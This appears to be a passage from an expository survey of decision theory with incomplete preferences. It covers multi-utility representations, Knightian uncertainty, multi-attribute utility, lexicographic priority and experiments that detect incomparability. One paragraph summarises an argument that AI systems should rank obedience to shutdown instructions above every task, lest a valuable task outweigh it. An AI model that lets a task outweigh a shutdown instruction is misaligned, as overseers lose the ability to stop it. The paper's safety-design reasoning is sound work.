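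A stricter rule permits an option only if it maximises expected utility on some function in the set. In *Coherent Choice Functions under Uncertainty*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane give axioms for choices of this kind. No weighted average of u₁ and u₂ puts teaching first among the careers, so this rule excludes it whether or not a coin is available. The rule can also permit different choices for two people who have the same preferences between every pair of options. Suppose a career scored 9 on both scales. Neither u₁ nor u₂ puts it first, but their average does. Someone whose set contains u₁, u₂ and their average could choose this career, but someone whose set contains only u₁ and u₂ could not.

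Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, asks when the lenient and strict rules coincide. They coincide if the agent can choose any lottery over the available options and its preferences are represented by a compact set of functions, each of which respects all its strict preferences. The functions in Dubra and colleagues' set often don't respect them all. The agent strictly prefers music to a 40 percent chance of law, for example, but both score 4 on u₁, so an agent that maximised u₁ alone might take the gamble. Using only averages that give some weight to both scales would prevent this, but the resulting set would not be compact, and in some problems a maximal option would maximise none of its functions.

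Evren's solution is to count p as strictly better than q only when every function gives p a strictly higher expected value. Music is then better than the gamble only when the chance of law is strictly below 0.4. This replaces closed continuity with the requirement that strict preferences persist under any sufficiently small change in the lotteries. An agent with both strict preferences and gaps cannot satisfy both kinds of continuity if strict preference is defined from weak preference in the usual way. The difference is slight for most practical purposes because it concerns only ties.

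### Infinitely many prizes

Dubra and colleagues left open whether their theorem holds when the prizes do not form a compact space, and whether it needs such a strong form of continuity. McCarthy and colleagues study the second question in a more general setting. They consider any mixture space, a set with a rule for mixing any two members in any proportion, and ask when a set of functions that respect the mixing represents an agent's preferences.

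One necessary condition is mixture continuity, which requires that if every mixture of x and y that contains some x is better than z, then y is at least as good as z. This excludes, for instance, lexicographic preferences, which treat one attribute as infinitely more important than another. Mixture continuity is also sufficient when the space has countable dimension, as the space of lotteries over finitely many prizes does. But McCarthy and colleagues prove that every mixture space of uncountable dimension has preferences that satisfy independence and mixture continuity but have no such representation. Lotteries over an infinite compact set of prizes form a space of uncountable dimension, so Dubra and colleagues could not have replaced closed continuity with mixture continuity. McCarthy and colleagues leave open whether a condition between the two in strength would be enough.

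They also prove that adding an axiom called countable domination to mixture continuity is sufficient in every case. One preference dominates another if the difference in value behind the second is at most finitely many times the difference behind the first. Countable domination requires a countable list of preferences such that every preference is dominated by one on the list. It is much weaker than the standard Archimedean axiom, under which every strict preference dominates all others. The careers example easily satisfies countable domination but violates the Archimedean axiom, because no multiple of an improvement on u₁ alone can make up for a loss on u₂. Countable domination is still stronger than necessary. Its main appeal is that it limits how complicated preferences can be without requiring the agent to make any particular comparison.

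In *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries*, Leonetti (2022) answers another of the open questions. He considers lotteries that each have finitely many possible prizes, drawn from a set of any size. Independence and a form of continuity guarantee a representation if that set is countable, but not if it is uncountable. This is consistent with the original theorem, which covers uncountable sets such as all sums of money from $0 to $1 million, because the two results use different notions of closeness. Dubra and colleagues count a prize of $500,000 as close to one of $500,001, so their continuity axiom restricts how preferences can vary between the two. Leonetti's notion doesn't take the similarity of prizes into account, so his axiom is weaker.

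Aryal (2025), in *Coordinate-Free Utility Theory*, applies the geometric method without lotteries. He treats an exchange of one option for another as a formal difference, collects the favourable exchanges in a cone, and shows that the functions non-negative on the cone are exactly the utility functions that respect the preferences. With finitely many options, a finite list of linear inequalities describes all of these functions. But preferences between sure outcomes barely constrain the utility values. In the careers example, any function that ranked L+ at least as high as L, and both L and M at least as high as C, would be admissible. These rankings alone could not establish that music is better than a 40 percent chance of law.

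### Gaps in beliefs

So far, the gaps in the agent's preferences have come from its tastes, but they can also arise because it does not know how likely the outcomes are. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002), which had circulated since 1986, developed this idea from the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Bewley's agent has one utility function and a set of probability distributions. It prefers one option to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set, so its preferences are complete when the probabilities are known.

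Suppose someone thinks the chance of rain tomorrow could be anything from 0.3 to 0.6. A bet gains 50 units of utility if it rains and loses 50 if it doesn't. Its expected value is between −20 and +10, so the person cannot rank taking the bet against declining it. The opposite bet has an expected value between −10 and +20, so the person cannot rank that against declining either. An agent with a single probability would want to take one of the two bets unless that probability was exactly 0.5.

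Bewley uses this to explain why people rarely bet with each other even when they disagree. If two people each assign a single probability to an event, and their probabilities differ, they can always find odds that both would accept. Two of Bewley's agents can do so only if one's lowest probability for the event is above the other's highest. For the same reason, an investor may decline a project whose prospects are hard to assess, even if not especially averse to known risks.

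### Keeping the status quo

Incomplete preferences alone do not explain why the person declines these bets, since taking one would be just as permissible. Bewley therefore adds the assumption of inertia, which says that an agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative. If we apply the same assumption to tastes, a lawyer offered a job as a musician stays in law, and a musician offered a job at a law firm stays in music. The lawyer would accept a better-paid law job, but the musician would still decline it.

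The status quo is hard to define because standard decision theory imagines an agent that chooses a plan for its whole life at the beginning, when there is nothing yet to keep. Bewley offers three definitions. In one, inertia applies only to opportunities that the agent had considered impossible, and the status quo is whatever it had planned before they appeared. In another, the agent foresees new opportunities but chooses a lifetime plan that uses them only if ignoring them would leave it with a worse plan than it could have had. Bewley proves that some undominated plan has this property. The third definition is looser and probably the one to use in applications. It says that people make approximate plans and abandon them only when they judge it necessary for an improvement.

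Bewley writes that "inertia is not a consequence of rationality". It is an extra assumption that a rational agent can satisfy, but choosing something incomparable to the status quo would be equally rational. He thinks the assumption protects the agent from exploitation by a series of trades, and it supplies most of the theory's testable predictions. Evidence for inertia would not by itself be evidence for incomplete preferences, since people may keep what they have for other reasons. The assumption is also of little help when there is no status quo, as when a student is choosing between two careers and has neither yet.

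A well-known alternative by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler keeps the set of probabilities but makes preferences complete by evaluating each option at its lowest expected utility. Such an agent would also decline both bets on rain if it started with the same utility whatever the weather. Suppose instead it already holds an asset worth 1,000 units if it rains and nothing otherwise. The asset's lowest expected value is 300, at a 0.3 chance of rain. Adding the bet against rain raises the lowest expected value to 320, so the agent accepts. Bewley's agent still declines, because the bet adds between −10 and +20 to its expected value. Bewley argues that when the Gilboa–Schmeidler agent's starting utility differs across states, it may behave much like an agent with a single probability.

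### Gaps in beliefs and tastes together

When someone cannot rank a bet against a sum of money, the cause may be their beliefs, their attitude to risk, or both. Karni and Vierø (2020), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, propose a way to separate and measure these. They measure gaps in belief by comparing a bet on an event with lotteries that offer the same prizes at known odds. The person above cannot rank a bet on rain against a lottery whose chance of winning is between 0.3 and 0.6, so the gap is 0.3 wide. If the person's preferences can be represented by a set of probabilities combined with a set of utility functions, this width does not depend on the prizes.

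To measure gaps in taste, Karni and Vierø compare a lottery at known odds with guaranteed sums. Suppose a person has two utility functions for money, one equal to the number of dollars and the other to its square root. A fair coin toss for $100 or nothing is worth $50 on the first function and $25 on the second, so the person cannot rank it against sums between those two, a gap of $25. A bet that pays $100 if it rains involves gaps in both taste and belief if the person puts the chance of rain only between 30% and 60%. The bet is worth between $30 and $60 on the first function and between $9 and $36 on the second, so the person cannot rank it against sums from $9 to $60. In a simple model of investment, Karni and Vierø show that wider gaps make a person's portfolio less predictable and less responsive to price changes.

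Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, distinguishes four representations according to where the gaps come from.

| Source of the gaps | Representation |
|---|---|
| Beliefs only | Several probability distributions, one utility function |
| Tastes only | One probability distribution, several utility functions |
| Beliefs and tastes, independently | Every distribution in one set with every utility function in another |
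| Beliefs and tastes, possibly linked | Particular pairs of a distribution and a utility function |

Nau found no compelling axioms for the independent case, but Galaabaatar and Karni supplied some in 2013. Bewley's agent is the special case with a single utility function. Representing preferences by particular probability–utility pairs is more general but mathematically less convenient, as Seidenfeld and colleagues discovered by considering two people who differ in both beliefs and values. If the two rank at least one pair of prizes the same way, the only probability–utility pairs that respect every strict preference they share are their own.

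Suppose two people both assign utility 1 to the best prize and 0 to the worst. One thinks the chance of rain is 0.8 and gives a concert ticket a utility of 0.2. The other thinks the chance of rain is 0.2 and gives the ticket a utility of 0.8. An option that gives the ticket if it rains and the worst prize otherwise is worth 0.16 to each of them. Both therefore prefer a 20 percent chance of the best prize, with the worst prize otherwise, which is worth 0.2. With a compromise that sets both the chance of rain and the utility of the ticket at 0.5, the ticket option is worth 0.25, so the preference is reversed.

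The set of acceptable pairs is therefore not convex, and it may consist of separate points. Seidenfeld and colleagues cannot use separating hyperplanes in their proof, so they extend the incomplete preferences one comparison at a time. The utilities they obtain are only almost independent of which state occurs. Treating the beliefs and values as independent would avoid the difficulty, but it would also make more options incomparable. It would pair the 0.8 chance of rain with the 0.8 utility, and 0.2 with 0.2, so the same option could be worth anything from 0.04 to 0.64. An agent with that representation could not rank the option below a 20 percent chance of the best prize, although both people do.

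Nau restores convexity by allowing the utility of a prize to depend on the state. Averaging the two people's valuations state by state gives a 0.5 chance of rain, with a ticket worth 0.32 in the rain and 0.68 in dry weather. This average respects all their shared preferences, but it makes the ticket's value depend on the weather, which neither person believes. When preferences are incomplete, the usual axiom against such dependence does not exclude these functions, because it guarantees only that at least one function in the set is state-independent. Nau needs a stronger axiom to obtain a set made up only of probability–utility pairs.

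### All beliefs or some belief

Bewley's agent weakly prefers an option only if every probability distribution in its set supports it. Nakamura and Yanagita (2025), in *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, compare this with a rule that requires support from at least one distribution. Ehud Lehrer and Roee Teper call preferences of this second kind justifiable, and they are complete but not generally transitive. If the chance of rain is between 0.3 and 0.6, some distribution supports the bet on rain and another supports declining it, so the agent counts as indifferent. If the bet improves slightly, each choice still has a distribution that supports it, so the agent remains indifferent.

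Nakamura and Yanagita study a more general agent with a collection of sets of distributions. Each set can be thought of as an adviser who is unsure of the probabilities. The agent weakly prefers f to g if every distribution of at least one adviser supports f. With one adviser, this is Bewley's rule. If every adviser has a single distribution, the preferences are justifiable. In general, the agent's preferences can be both incomplete and intransitive.

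The 2025 results cover such an agent when it also satisfies completeness or a weakened form of transitivity. The weakened form requires that if a sure prize x is at least as good as an uncertain option, and that option is at least as good as a sure prize y, then x is at least as good as y. Both results combine the original test with its mirror image, which f passes if every adviser has at least one distribution that supports f. The agent's preferences are complete exactly when it can be described as preferring f whenever f passes either test. They satisfy the weakened transitivity exactly when it can be described as requiring f to pass both. If both axioms hold, the agent averages the margins by which f passes or fails the two tests.

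Leonetti proves a similar result for tastes. A family of sets of utility functions can represent any preference relation over lotteries that is reflexive and satisfies independence, even if the relation is not complete, transitive or continuous. The agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when every set in the family contains at least one function that gives p at least as high an expected value as q.

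## Options with several attributes

Most people can compare two salaries more easily than two whole jobs. In multi-attribute utility theory, the agent therefore scores each option separately on every attribute it cares about, and a formula combines the scores into a single utility. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) worked out the standard version in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*, which appeared as a book the following year.

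Suppose a person scores three jobs from 0 to 10 on pay and free time. J1 scores 8 for pay and 3 for free time, J2 scores 5 and 7, and J3 scores 4 and 4. J2 beats J3 on both attributes, so it is better however much each attribute matters. To compare J1 with either of the others, the person needs some view of how much free time a point of pay is worth.

### When attributes can have separate scores

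Separate scores make sense only if the value of one attribute does not depend too much on the level of another. *Constructing Multiattribute Utility Functions for Decision Analysis* (Abbas, 2010) gives the example of a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, which fails this condition. How thick someone wants the peanut butter depends on how thick the jelly is, so the peanut butter has no score of its own.

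Keeney's *Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (1975) uses two conditions. Two attributes are *preferentially independent* of the rest if the agent's preferences between combinations of the two don't depend on the levels at which the rest are held fixed. Suppose commute time is another attribute of the jobs. Someone who prefers J1's combination of pay and free time to J2's when both commutes take ten minutes must also prefer it when both take an hour. This could easily fail, since a long commute may make the remaining free time more valuable.

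*Utility independence* is the corresponding condition for lotteries. An attribute is utility independent of the others if preferences between lotteries over that attribute alone do not depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, a person with a free-time score of 3 might be indifferent between a pay score of 5 for certain and a coin toss between 2 and 10. If pay is utility independent of free time, the person would also be indifferent with a free-time score of 8.

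With two attributes, it is enough that each is utility independent of the other. With three or more, Keeney's theorem needs only one attribute, say pay, to be utility independent of all the others, provided that pay paired with each other attribute in turn is preferentially independent of the rest. The agent's utility function then has one of two forms. The additive form is

u(x₁, …, xₙ) = k₁u₁(x₁) + … + kₙuₙ(xₙ),

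and the multiplicative form is

1 + k·u(x₁, …, xₙ) = (1 + k·k₁u₁(x₁)) × … × (1 + k·kₙuₙ(xₙ)).

Each uᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level of its attribute to 1 at the best. The scaling constant kᵢ is the utility of an option that is best on attribute i and worst on every other attribute. The function is additive if the constants add up to 1 and multiplicative otherwise. In the multiplicative case, k is the non-zero value above −1 that gives an option with the best level of every attribute a utility of 1.

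Two coin tosses show how the two forms differ. The first gives the best pay and the most free time on heads, and the worst pay and the least free time on tails. The second gives the best pay and the least free time on heads, and the worst pay and the most free time on tails. Each attribute has the same even chance of its best level in both tosses, so an agent with an additive function is indifferent between them. If the constants are instead 0.4 for pay and 0.3 for free time, the first toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.35. These constants would suit someone who sees little point in money without time to spend it. If the constants add up to more than 1, the agent prefers the second toss, because one good attribute largely makes up for a bad one.

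An agent may rank sure options additively and still need the multiplicative form for lotteries. Abbas gives the example of a person who receives x this year and y next year and ranks sure payments by x + βy, where β is a discount factor. If this person is averse to risk in a particular way, their utility function is −e^(−γ(x + βy)), where γ measures the aversion. This function is a product of one term for each year.

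Both forms require one utility function and one constant for each attribute. None of the questions involves trade-offs between more than two attributes, or lotteries over more than one. This made the method practical for large problems, and *Multiplicative Utility Functions* describes its use on a six-attribute problem about Mexico City's airport. Keeney also reports an early test by Yntema and Klem, who fitted a more general formula to the judgements of twenty US Air Force pilots about the safety of landing in different conditions. Each pilot then picked the preferable situation from each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem found that the choices matched the formula satisfactorily. But the pilots had to pick one situation every time, so the test could not have revealed a gap in anyone's ranking.

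### Exact weights and ranges of weights

If the additive form holds for the three jobs and utility rises in proportion to each score, the only unknown is the weight w on pay, with 1 − w on free time. An exact weight gives each job a single number, so the ranking is complete.

The usual way of measuring attributes against each other also relies on completeness. An analyst starts with J3, at (4, 4), and raises free time by one point to get (4, 5). The analyst then asks the person what pay score would make a job with a free-time score of 4 exactly as good. If the answer is 5, the step in pay from 4 to 5 is worth one point of free time. Repeating the question from (5, 5) measures the next step, and so on, until the pay scale is divided into steps of equal value. Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, call the result a standard sequence. A person with gaps in their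 preferences may be unable to answer the question. They may be sure that a pay score of 4.4 is too low and 5.5 is high enough, but have no view about the scores in between.

Such answers limit the weight to a range. If a point of free time is worth between 0.43 and 1.5 points of pay, the pay weight is between 0.4 and 0.7. The three jobs then have the following totals.

| Job | Pay | Free time | Total at w = 0.4 | Total at w = 0.6 | Total at w = 0.7 |
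|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J1 | 8 | 3 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| J2 | 5 | 7 | 6.2 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| J3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

J1 and J2 both beat J3 at every weight in the range. J1 scores four points more than J3 for pay and one point less for free time, so it beats J3 whenever w is above 0.2. Even a rough view of the trade-off can therefore be enough to rank options that can't be ranked by comparing them attribute by attribute.

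J1 and J2 remain incomparable. J1 has three more points of pay and four fewer of free time, so the two score equally when 3w = 4(1 − w), or w = 4/7 (about 0.57). J1 scores higher when the weight on pay is above 4/7, and J2 scores higher when it is below. If the person can narrow the range to between 0.6 and 0.7, J1 comes first at every remaining weight. Narrowing it to between 0.5 and 0.6 would leave the jobs incomparable, because that range still contains 4/7.

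The gap also passes the small-improvement test, because raising J1's pay score from 8 to 9 still leaves it worse than J2 at w = 0.4 and better at w = 0.7. No pay rise within the scale would make J1 at least as good as J2 at every weight in the range, because its pay score would have to reach 11. Two more points of free time would do so, and would make J1 better than J2 at every weight above 0.4.

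A range of weights is a simple case of the multi-utility representation, with one utility function for each weight. Checking the weights 0.4 and 0.7 is enough, because a job that scores higher than another at both also scores higher at every weight in between.

Weights are meaningful only relative to the scales. If a pay score of 10 means $60,000, moving from the worst pay to the best matters less than if it means $200,000, so the same person should give pay a lower weight. Giving pay between 40 and 70 percent of the weight therefore has no definite meaning unless the end points of the scale are known. Additive weights also imply a constant rate of exchange between attributes, which Abbas thinks is often unrealistic. In his example of wealth and air, the money needed to compensate for losing some air depends on how much air is left. A wider range of weights does not solve this problem, because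 every weight in the range still implies a constant rate.

Keeney recommends varying the parameters of a finished utility function to see whether the best option changes. The arithmetic is the same as for a range of weights, but the purpose is different. If the person has an exact weight and the analyst has measured it imprecisely, the analyst doesn't yet know how the person ranks J1 and J2, and further questions should settle it. If the person has no exact weight, further questions may eventually stop narrowing the range. Pressing for a number at that point would produce a complete ranking, but the person would have made up part of it to answer the question.

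### Lexicographic priority

A person can also rank every job without using weights. Someone who decides by pay, and considers free time only to break ties, ranks J1 first, J2 second and J3 third. Someone who decides by free time, and considers pay only to break ties, ranks them J2, J3, J1. Such preferences are called lexicographic because dictionaries order words this way, by the first letter and then by the second. They are complete but violate continuity.

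Suppose the person who puts pay first ranks lotteries by expected pay and uses expected free time only to break ties. This person prefers J1, at (8, 3), to J2, at (5, 7), and J2 to a job at (5, 3). Continuity requires the person to prefer J2 to a gamble that gives J1 with some small enough positive probability p and the (5, 3) job otherwise. But the gamble's expected pay score is 5 + 3p, which is higher than J2's score of 5 for any positive p. The person therefore violates continuity, and would give up J2's four extra points of free time even for a one-in-a-million chance of J1.

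No ordinary weight can reproduce these preferences. With a pay weight of 0.99, an advantage of one point in free time still outweighs an advantage of 0.01 in pay. Any weight below 1 has the same problem when the difference in pay is small enough, and a weight of exactly 1 leaves ties in pay unbroken. A vector, here (expected pay, expected free time), can represent the preferences if options are ranked by the first entry, and by the second only when the first entries are equal.

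Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean because they lack a property of ordinary numbers, that enough copies of any positive number, however small, will exceed any other. The theory dates from the 1950s. Herzberg (2009), in *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory*, derives one version directly from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. He adds to the ordinary prizes a series of special prizes, each so valuable that the slightest chance of it is better than any lottery over lesser prizes. Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity among the ordinary prizes then guarantee a vector of utilities. Its entries are the probability of the highest special prize, the probability of the next, and so on, followed by the ordinary prizes' contribution to expected utility. Herzberg's main historical example is Pascal's wager, in which salvation is the special prize.

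A single number can replace the vector if infinite numbers are allowed. Herzberg uses the hyperreals, an extension of the real numbers, and gives the special prizes utilities of I, I², I³ and so on, where I is infinitely large. He calls the special prizes "incommensurably preferable" to lesser ones, meaning that they trump the lesser prizes, not that the two are incomparable.

Under lexicographic priority, the most important outcome decides nearly every choice, because uncertain options almost always differ at least slightly in their chance of producing it. The other attributes therefore hardly ever matter. A gap in the preferences instead leaves many choices undecided.

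### Giving up both axioms

Preferences can be both incomplete and lexicographic. Suppose the person choosing a job has a sick child and would give up any job for the slightest chance of a cure. Between jobs, the weight on pay is still anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. The person will choose whichever option gives the child a higher chance of a cure. If the chances are equal, J1 and J2 are incomparable.

Herzberg proves that a vector of utilities still exists in such cases, but the vector, like Aumann's single utility function, also ranks pairs that the person does not rank. For example, if the vector's first entry is the chance of a cure and its second is the job's total at w = 0.5, it ranks J2 above J1, by 6 to 5.5. We can represent this person's preferences fully by replacing the set of utility functions in the multi-utility representation with a set of vectors, one for each weight between 0.4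 and 0.7.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that designers of AI systems need to allow for both incomplete preferences and lexicographic priorities. A person forced to choose between incomparable options may choose differently the next time, and a system that assumes complete preferences would treat this as irrational. They give obedience to shutdown instructions lexicographic priority over every task, because if obedience were one attribute in an ordinary additive utility function, a valuable enough task could outweigh it.

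### People with several priorities

Keeney and Raiffa combine the attributes into one overall utility function, whereas Flanigan and Si (2026) keep them separate in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*. They study people who are asked how an automated rule should make decisions such as which patient gets a kidney. Each person has several priorities, such as saving as many people as possible or protecting their own family. Each priority gives a complete ranking of the possible rules and has an exact weight, but the person may still be unable to choose.

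This is possible because Flanigan and Si add up the weighted support for each side separately. If both totals are small, they call the person indifferent, since too little is at stake. Unlike indifference as defined earlier, this kind can persist after a small improvement to one option. If enough is at stake but the totals differ by too small a share of their sum, the person is in conflict. Suppose pay and free time have equal weight and the required share is 20 percent. J1's advantage in pay counts for 1.5 and J2's advantage in free time for 2. The difference of 0.5 is about 14 percent of the sum, so the person is in conflict and cannot choose.

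An exact weight therefore makes a ranking complete only if the person is willing to act on even the smallest difference in the totals. Conflict of this kind is closely related to a range of weights. A lead of 20 percent of the sum is just enough to survive a one-fifth cut in the weight of every supporting consideration and a one-fifth increase in the weight of every opposing one. In the example, this is the same as letting the pay weight vary between 0.4 and 0.6, a range that contains 4/7.

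Researchers usually learn people's preferences by asking them to pick one of two options, with no way to decline. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each talked through three choices about kidney allocation. Eighteen showed some sign of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was hard, and eight did so on at least two of the three choices. Hesitation is weak evidence of a gap in someone's preferences, because people can also find it hard to work out a ranking they do have. In simulations where people resolved their conflicts arbitrarily or by a rule the learner did not expect, forced answers led to large errors on some measures and modest errors on others. Allowing people to report indecision made learning considerably faster. In the jobs example, for instance, the answer "I can't choose between J1 and J2" reveals that 4/7 lies within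 the person's range.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, also allow "incomparable" as an answer in a method for training AI systems from people's comparisons. They show that the extra answer makes the preferences harder to fit. When two options conflict sharply, the model must give "incomparable" a high probability whichever option comes first, but when the options are equally good on every objective, it must make indifference the most likely answer. The probability of "incomparable" therefore falls and then rises again as the differences between the options change sign. With two or more objectives, this means the fitting problem cannot be convex, which removes the guarantee that a search has found the best fit once it can find no further local improvement.

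### What pairwise questions cannot recover

Pairwise questions cannot reveal some priorities, even if the person never hesitates. A rule that decides many cases can be treated as an option with many attributes, one for each case. A priority is *perfectly separable* if its utility difference between two decisions in one case is the same whatever the rule does in the others. Its utility for the whole rule is then a sum over cases, as in the additive form. Priorities about fairness often lack this property because they depend on the overall pattern of decisions.

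In Flanigan and Si's simplest example, a rule must give each of two identical goods to one of two people, here called Ann and Bob. An egalitarian wants each person to get one, so if asked only about the first good, they would give it to whoever is not getting the second. Flanigan and Si assume that people answer by summarising over everything the rule might do elsewhere, without singling out any possibility. The reasons for choosing Ann and for choosing Bob then cancel exactly, so egalitarianism has no effect on the answer.

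If the person also gives a little weight to family, and Ann is a relative, family alone determines which answer is more likely. Suppose egalitarianism has a weight of 0.9 and family 0.1. A learner that assumes separability concludes that only family matters and gives Ann both goods. By the person's own priorities, this outcome is worth 0.1, while giving one good to each is worth 0.95. More data would not help, because the answers would be the same for any egalitarian weight below 1.

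Other priorities do affect the person's answers, but in a misleading way. Suppose the person wants Ann to receive 55 percent of the goods and Bob 45 percent. With only two goods, the best rule still gives them one each. But leaving Ann with nothing is slightly worse than leaving Bob with nothing, so the person leans towards Ann when asked about either good. A learner that treats these answers separately gives her both. It can fit every answer perfectly, so the mistake would not show up in the data.

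The result about egalitarianism depends on how people imagine the rest of the rule. Someone who assumed that Bob was already getting the second good would favour Ann for the first, so egalitarianism would affect their answer. But the learner would have to know about this assumption to interpret the answer. Flanigan and Si propose asking people directly for their priorities and using these to interpret their choices, but they leave the details to future work.

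## Finding incomparability in what people choose

When someone must choose between two jobs and takes J1, an observer can't tell whether they prefer it, are indifferent, or have no ranking. Watching more choices may not help. If the person's pay weight could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, but they settle every hard choice as if it were 0.5, they will make the same choices as someone whose weight is exactly 0.5.

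Researchers therefore look for signs other than the choice itself, though each of these can have other causes.

| Possible sign of a gap | Other possible causes |
|---|---|
| Putting off the choice | Tiredness, a wish for more information, or a dislike of deciding |
| Paying to avoid choosing | The same causes, if they are strong enough to be worth the price |
| Letting a random device choose | Indifference, or a liking for randomising |
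| Reversing the choice when the question comes up again | Indifference, mistakes, or learning |
| Staying undecided after a sweetening | Not noticing the sweetening, or expecting to know more later |

### Declining to choose

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues tested whether people choose more consistently when they are free not to choose. In two experiments at the University of St Andrews, 282 participants saw 26 menus of two to five headsets with similar prices but different features. Of the participants, 128 had to choose from every menu, while the other 154 could answer "I'm not choosing now". Each participant later made a final choice from one randomly drawn menu, and one in four won the headset they chose. Winners who had deferred on that menu paid £1 in the first experiment and 50p in the second, and switching from an earlier choice cost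 more.

About a third of those who could defer did so at least once, and they deferred on nearly half of the menus. In this group, 71 percent never contradicted themselves in the choices they did make, compared with 57 percent of those who had to choose. But people who defer make fewer choices, so they have fewer chances to contradict themselves. Costa-Gomes and colleagues correct for this by simulating people who choose at random from the same menus and subtracting the percentage of them who never contradict themselves. The figures are then about 61 and 57 percent, which reduces the difference from 14 points to 4.

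A personality questionnaire that measured indecisiveness provides better evidence. Among participants who had to choose, 47 percent of the most indecisive third made fully consistent choices, compared with 70 percent of the most decisive third. When participants could defer, the figures were 78 and 72 percent. Forced choice seems to cause inconsistency mainly in people who find it hard to decide.

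Costa-Gomes and colleagues also fitted a model in which a person chooses only if one option is at least as good as all the others, and otherwise defers. One participant chose each of two headsets over the same two rivals, but deferred when the two chosen headsets were offered together and again when all four were offered. For 81 percent of the people who deferred, this model fits better than a complete ranking does. This is a weak test, because a complete ranking never predicts deferral. More usefully, people did not defer more often on larger menus or later in the session, which counts against overload and tiredness as explanations.

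However, 58 other people in the first experiment deferred, at a possible cost of £1, when only one headset was on offer, so they had nothing to compare. The researchers left these people out of the main analysis and accept that deferral alone cannot identify incomplete preferences.

### Reversing and randomising

People often change their answer when they face the same question again. *Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) cites a 2017 experiment by Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva in which 90 percent of participants picked different lotteries when other questions separated the repeats, and 71 percent did even when the repeats came one after another.

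Some reversals disappear with practice. In Dohmen and Gerasimou's *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (2024), 308 people in Britain and Germany faced the same 15 menus of money lotteries five times, without feedback. By the last round, the choices of 57.5 percent fitted a strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. About a quarter of participants were consistent throughout, and about half of these seemed to be indifferent between at least two lotteries. Participants could also defer choosing at a small cost. They rarely did, and mostly when the lotteries were complicated or none was clearly better. The rate of deferral stayed steady across rounds, so practice apparently did not remove the reasons for it.

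The way a researcher asks can also change the answer. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues in which some people chose between two options, while others stated what level of one attribute would make the options equally good. Of the 104 people in the first group, 48 percent chose one particular option, but only 12 percent of the 170 people in the second group gave answers that favoured it. People gave the more prominent attribute more weight when choosing. Random mistakes would not push answers in one direction. If people have only a range of weights, the method may determine which weight they use, but a bias in either method could have the same effect on people with exact weights.

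Letting a random device choose is also an ambiguous sign of incomparability. Elena Cettolin and Arno Riedl asked people to choose repeatedly between a lottery with known odds and a bet with unknown odds, or to let a device decide. Half let the device decide more than once, although someone with a complete ranking should be indifferent at no more than one setting of the odds. In a follow-up, about half of these repeat randomisers would never pay a small amount to randomise, while about a third always would. Cettolin and Riedl attribute the refusal to pay to gaps in belief like those of Bewley's agent, and the willingness to pay to a liking for randomising. Some people randomise even when one option is obviously better. In another experiment that Adeney cites, participants could combine two sums of money in a lottery, and more than 70 percent of the mixtures they made gave the smaller sum some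 chance.

Adeney designed a test to separate three explanations for why people mix lotteries: they like mixtures, they have a preference but choose noisily, or they don't know what they prefer. Each of 900 online participants could first mix two lotteries, say 70 percent A and 30 percent B, and then mix A with that mixture. Someone who made the first mixture because they liked it best should now give it all or nearly all the weight. Someone with a noisy preference for A should again give A more than half. Participants who didn't know what they preferred could opt out and receive a lottery that the experimenter had fixed in advance but did not show them.

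Participants opted out of 10 to 15 percent of the first questions. About half of the remaining answers were genuine mixtures. Of these mixtures, 75 to 80 percent fitted noisy choice and fewer than 15 percent fitted a liking for mixtures. Adeney concludes that noisy choice is the main explanation and that uncertainty about preferences contributes little.

The test may understate how common gaps are. Opting out meant accepting an unseen lottery, which even someone unable to rank A and B might find unattractive. Adeney's definition of noisy choice also includes people who have a set of utility functions and use one at random each time. Any expected utility function that ranks A above B also ranks A above a mixture of the two, so someone who favours A on 70 percent of draws in the first part will do so in the second part too. People who settle a gap this way would therefore count as choosing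 noisily.

### Telling a gap from indifference

In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) measured indifference by letting people pick more than one option. 138 participants saw 50 menus drawn from six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20. One menu then counted for payment. Participants who had picked everything on it received a pair at random. The others made a final choice, and lost some of their cash payment if they took a pair they had not picked earlier. Someone with a complete ranking therefore has no reason to pick everything unless they are indifferent between all the options. The choices of 100 participants (72 percent) came reasonably close to maximising utility, and 83 percent of these participants appeared to be indifferent between at least two pairs.

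This reasoning does not extend to people with gaps in their preferences. Someone who can't rank two pairs of cards might also pick both, so some of the apparent indifferences may be gaps. Sweetening one pair, for example by adding a pound to it, could distinguish indifference from a gap.

In a 2006 experiment described by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, Eric Danan and Anthony Ziegelmeyer let participants keep a choice between a lottery and a sum of cash open for a week, or commit at once to a slightly improved version of either. An indifferent person would take the improvement, so the researchers counted participants who preferred to keep the choice open as having a gap in their preferences. But someone who expected to form a preference during the week might also have waited.

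Researchers can also ask people whether they are sure of their preferences. Robin Cubitt and colleagues had participants compare a lottery with a rising series of cash sums, report the sums for which they were unsure which they preferred, and give a best estimate of the sum they valued as much as the lottery. Only the best estimate affected the payment, so participants had no financial reason to report their range of uncertainty accurately.

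### What contradictory choices reveal

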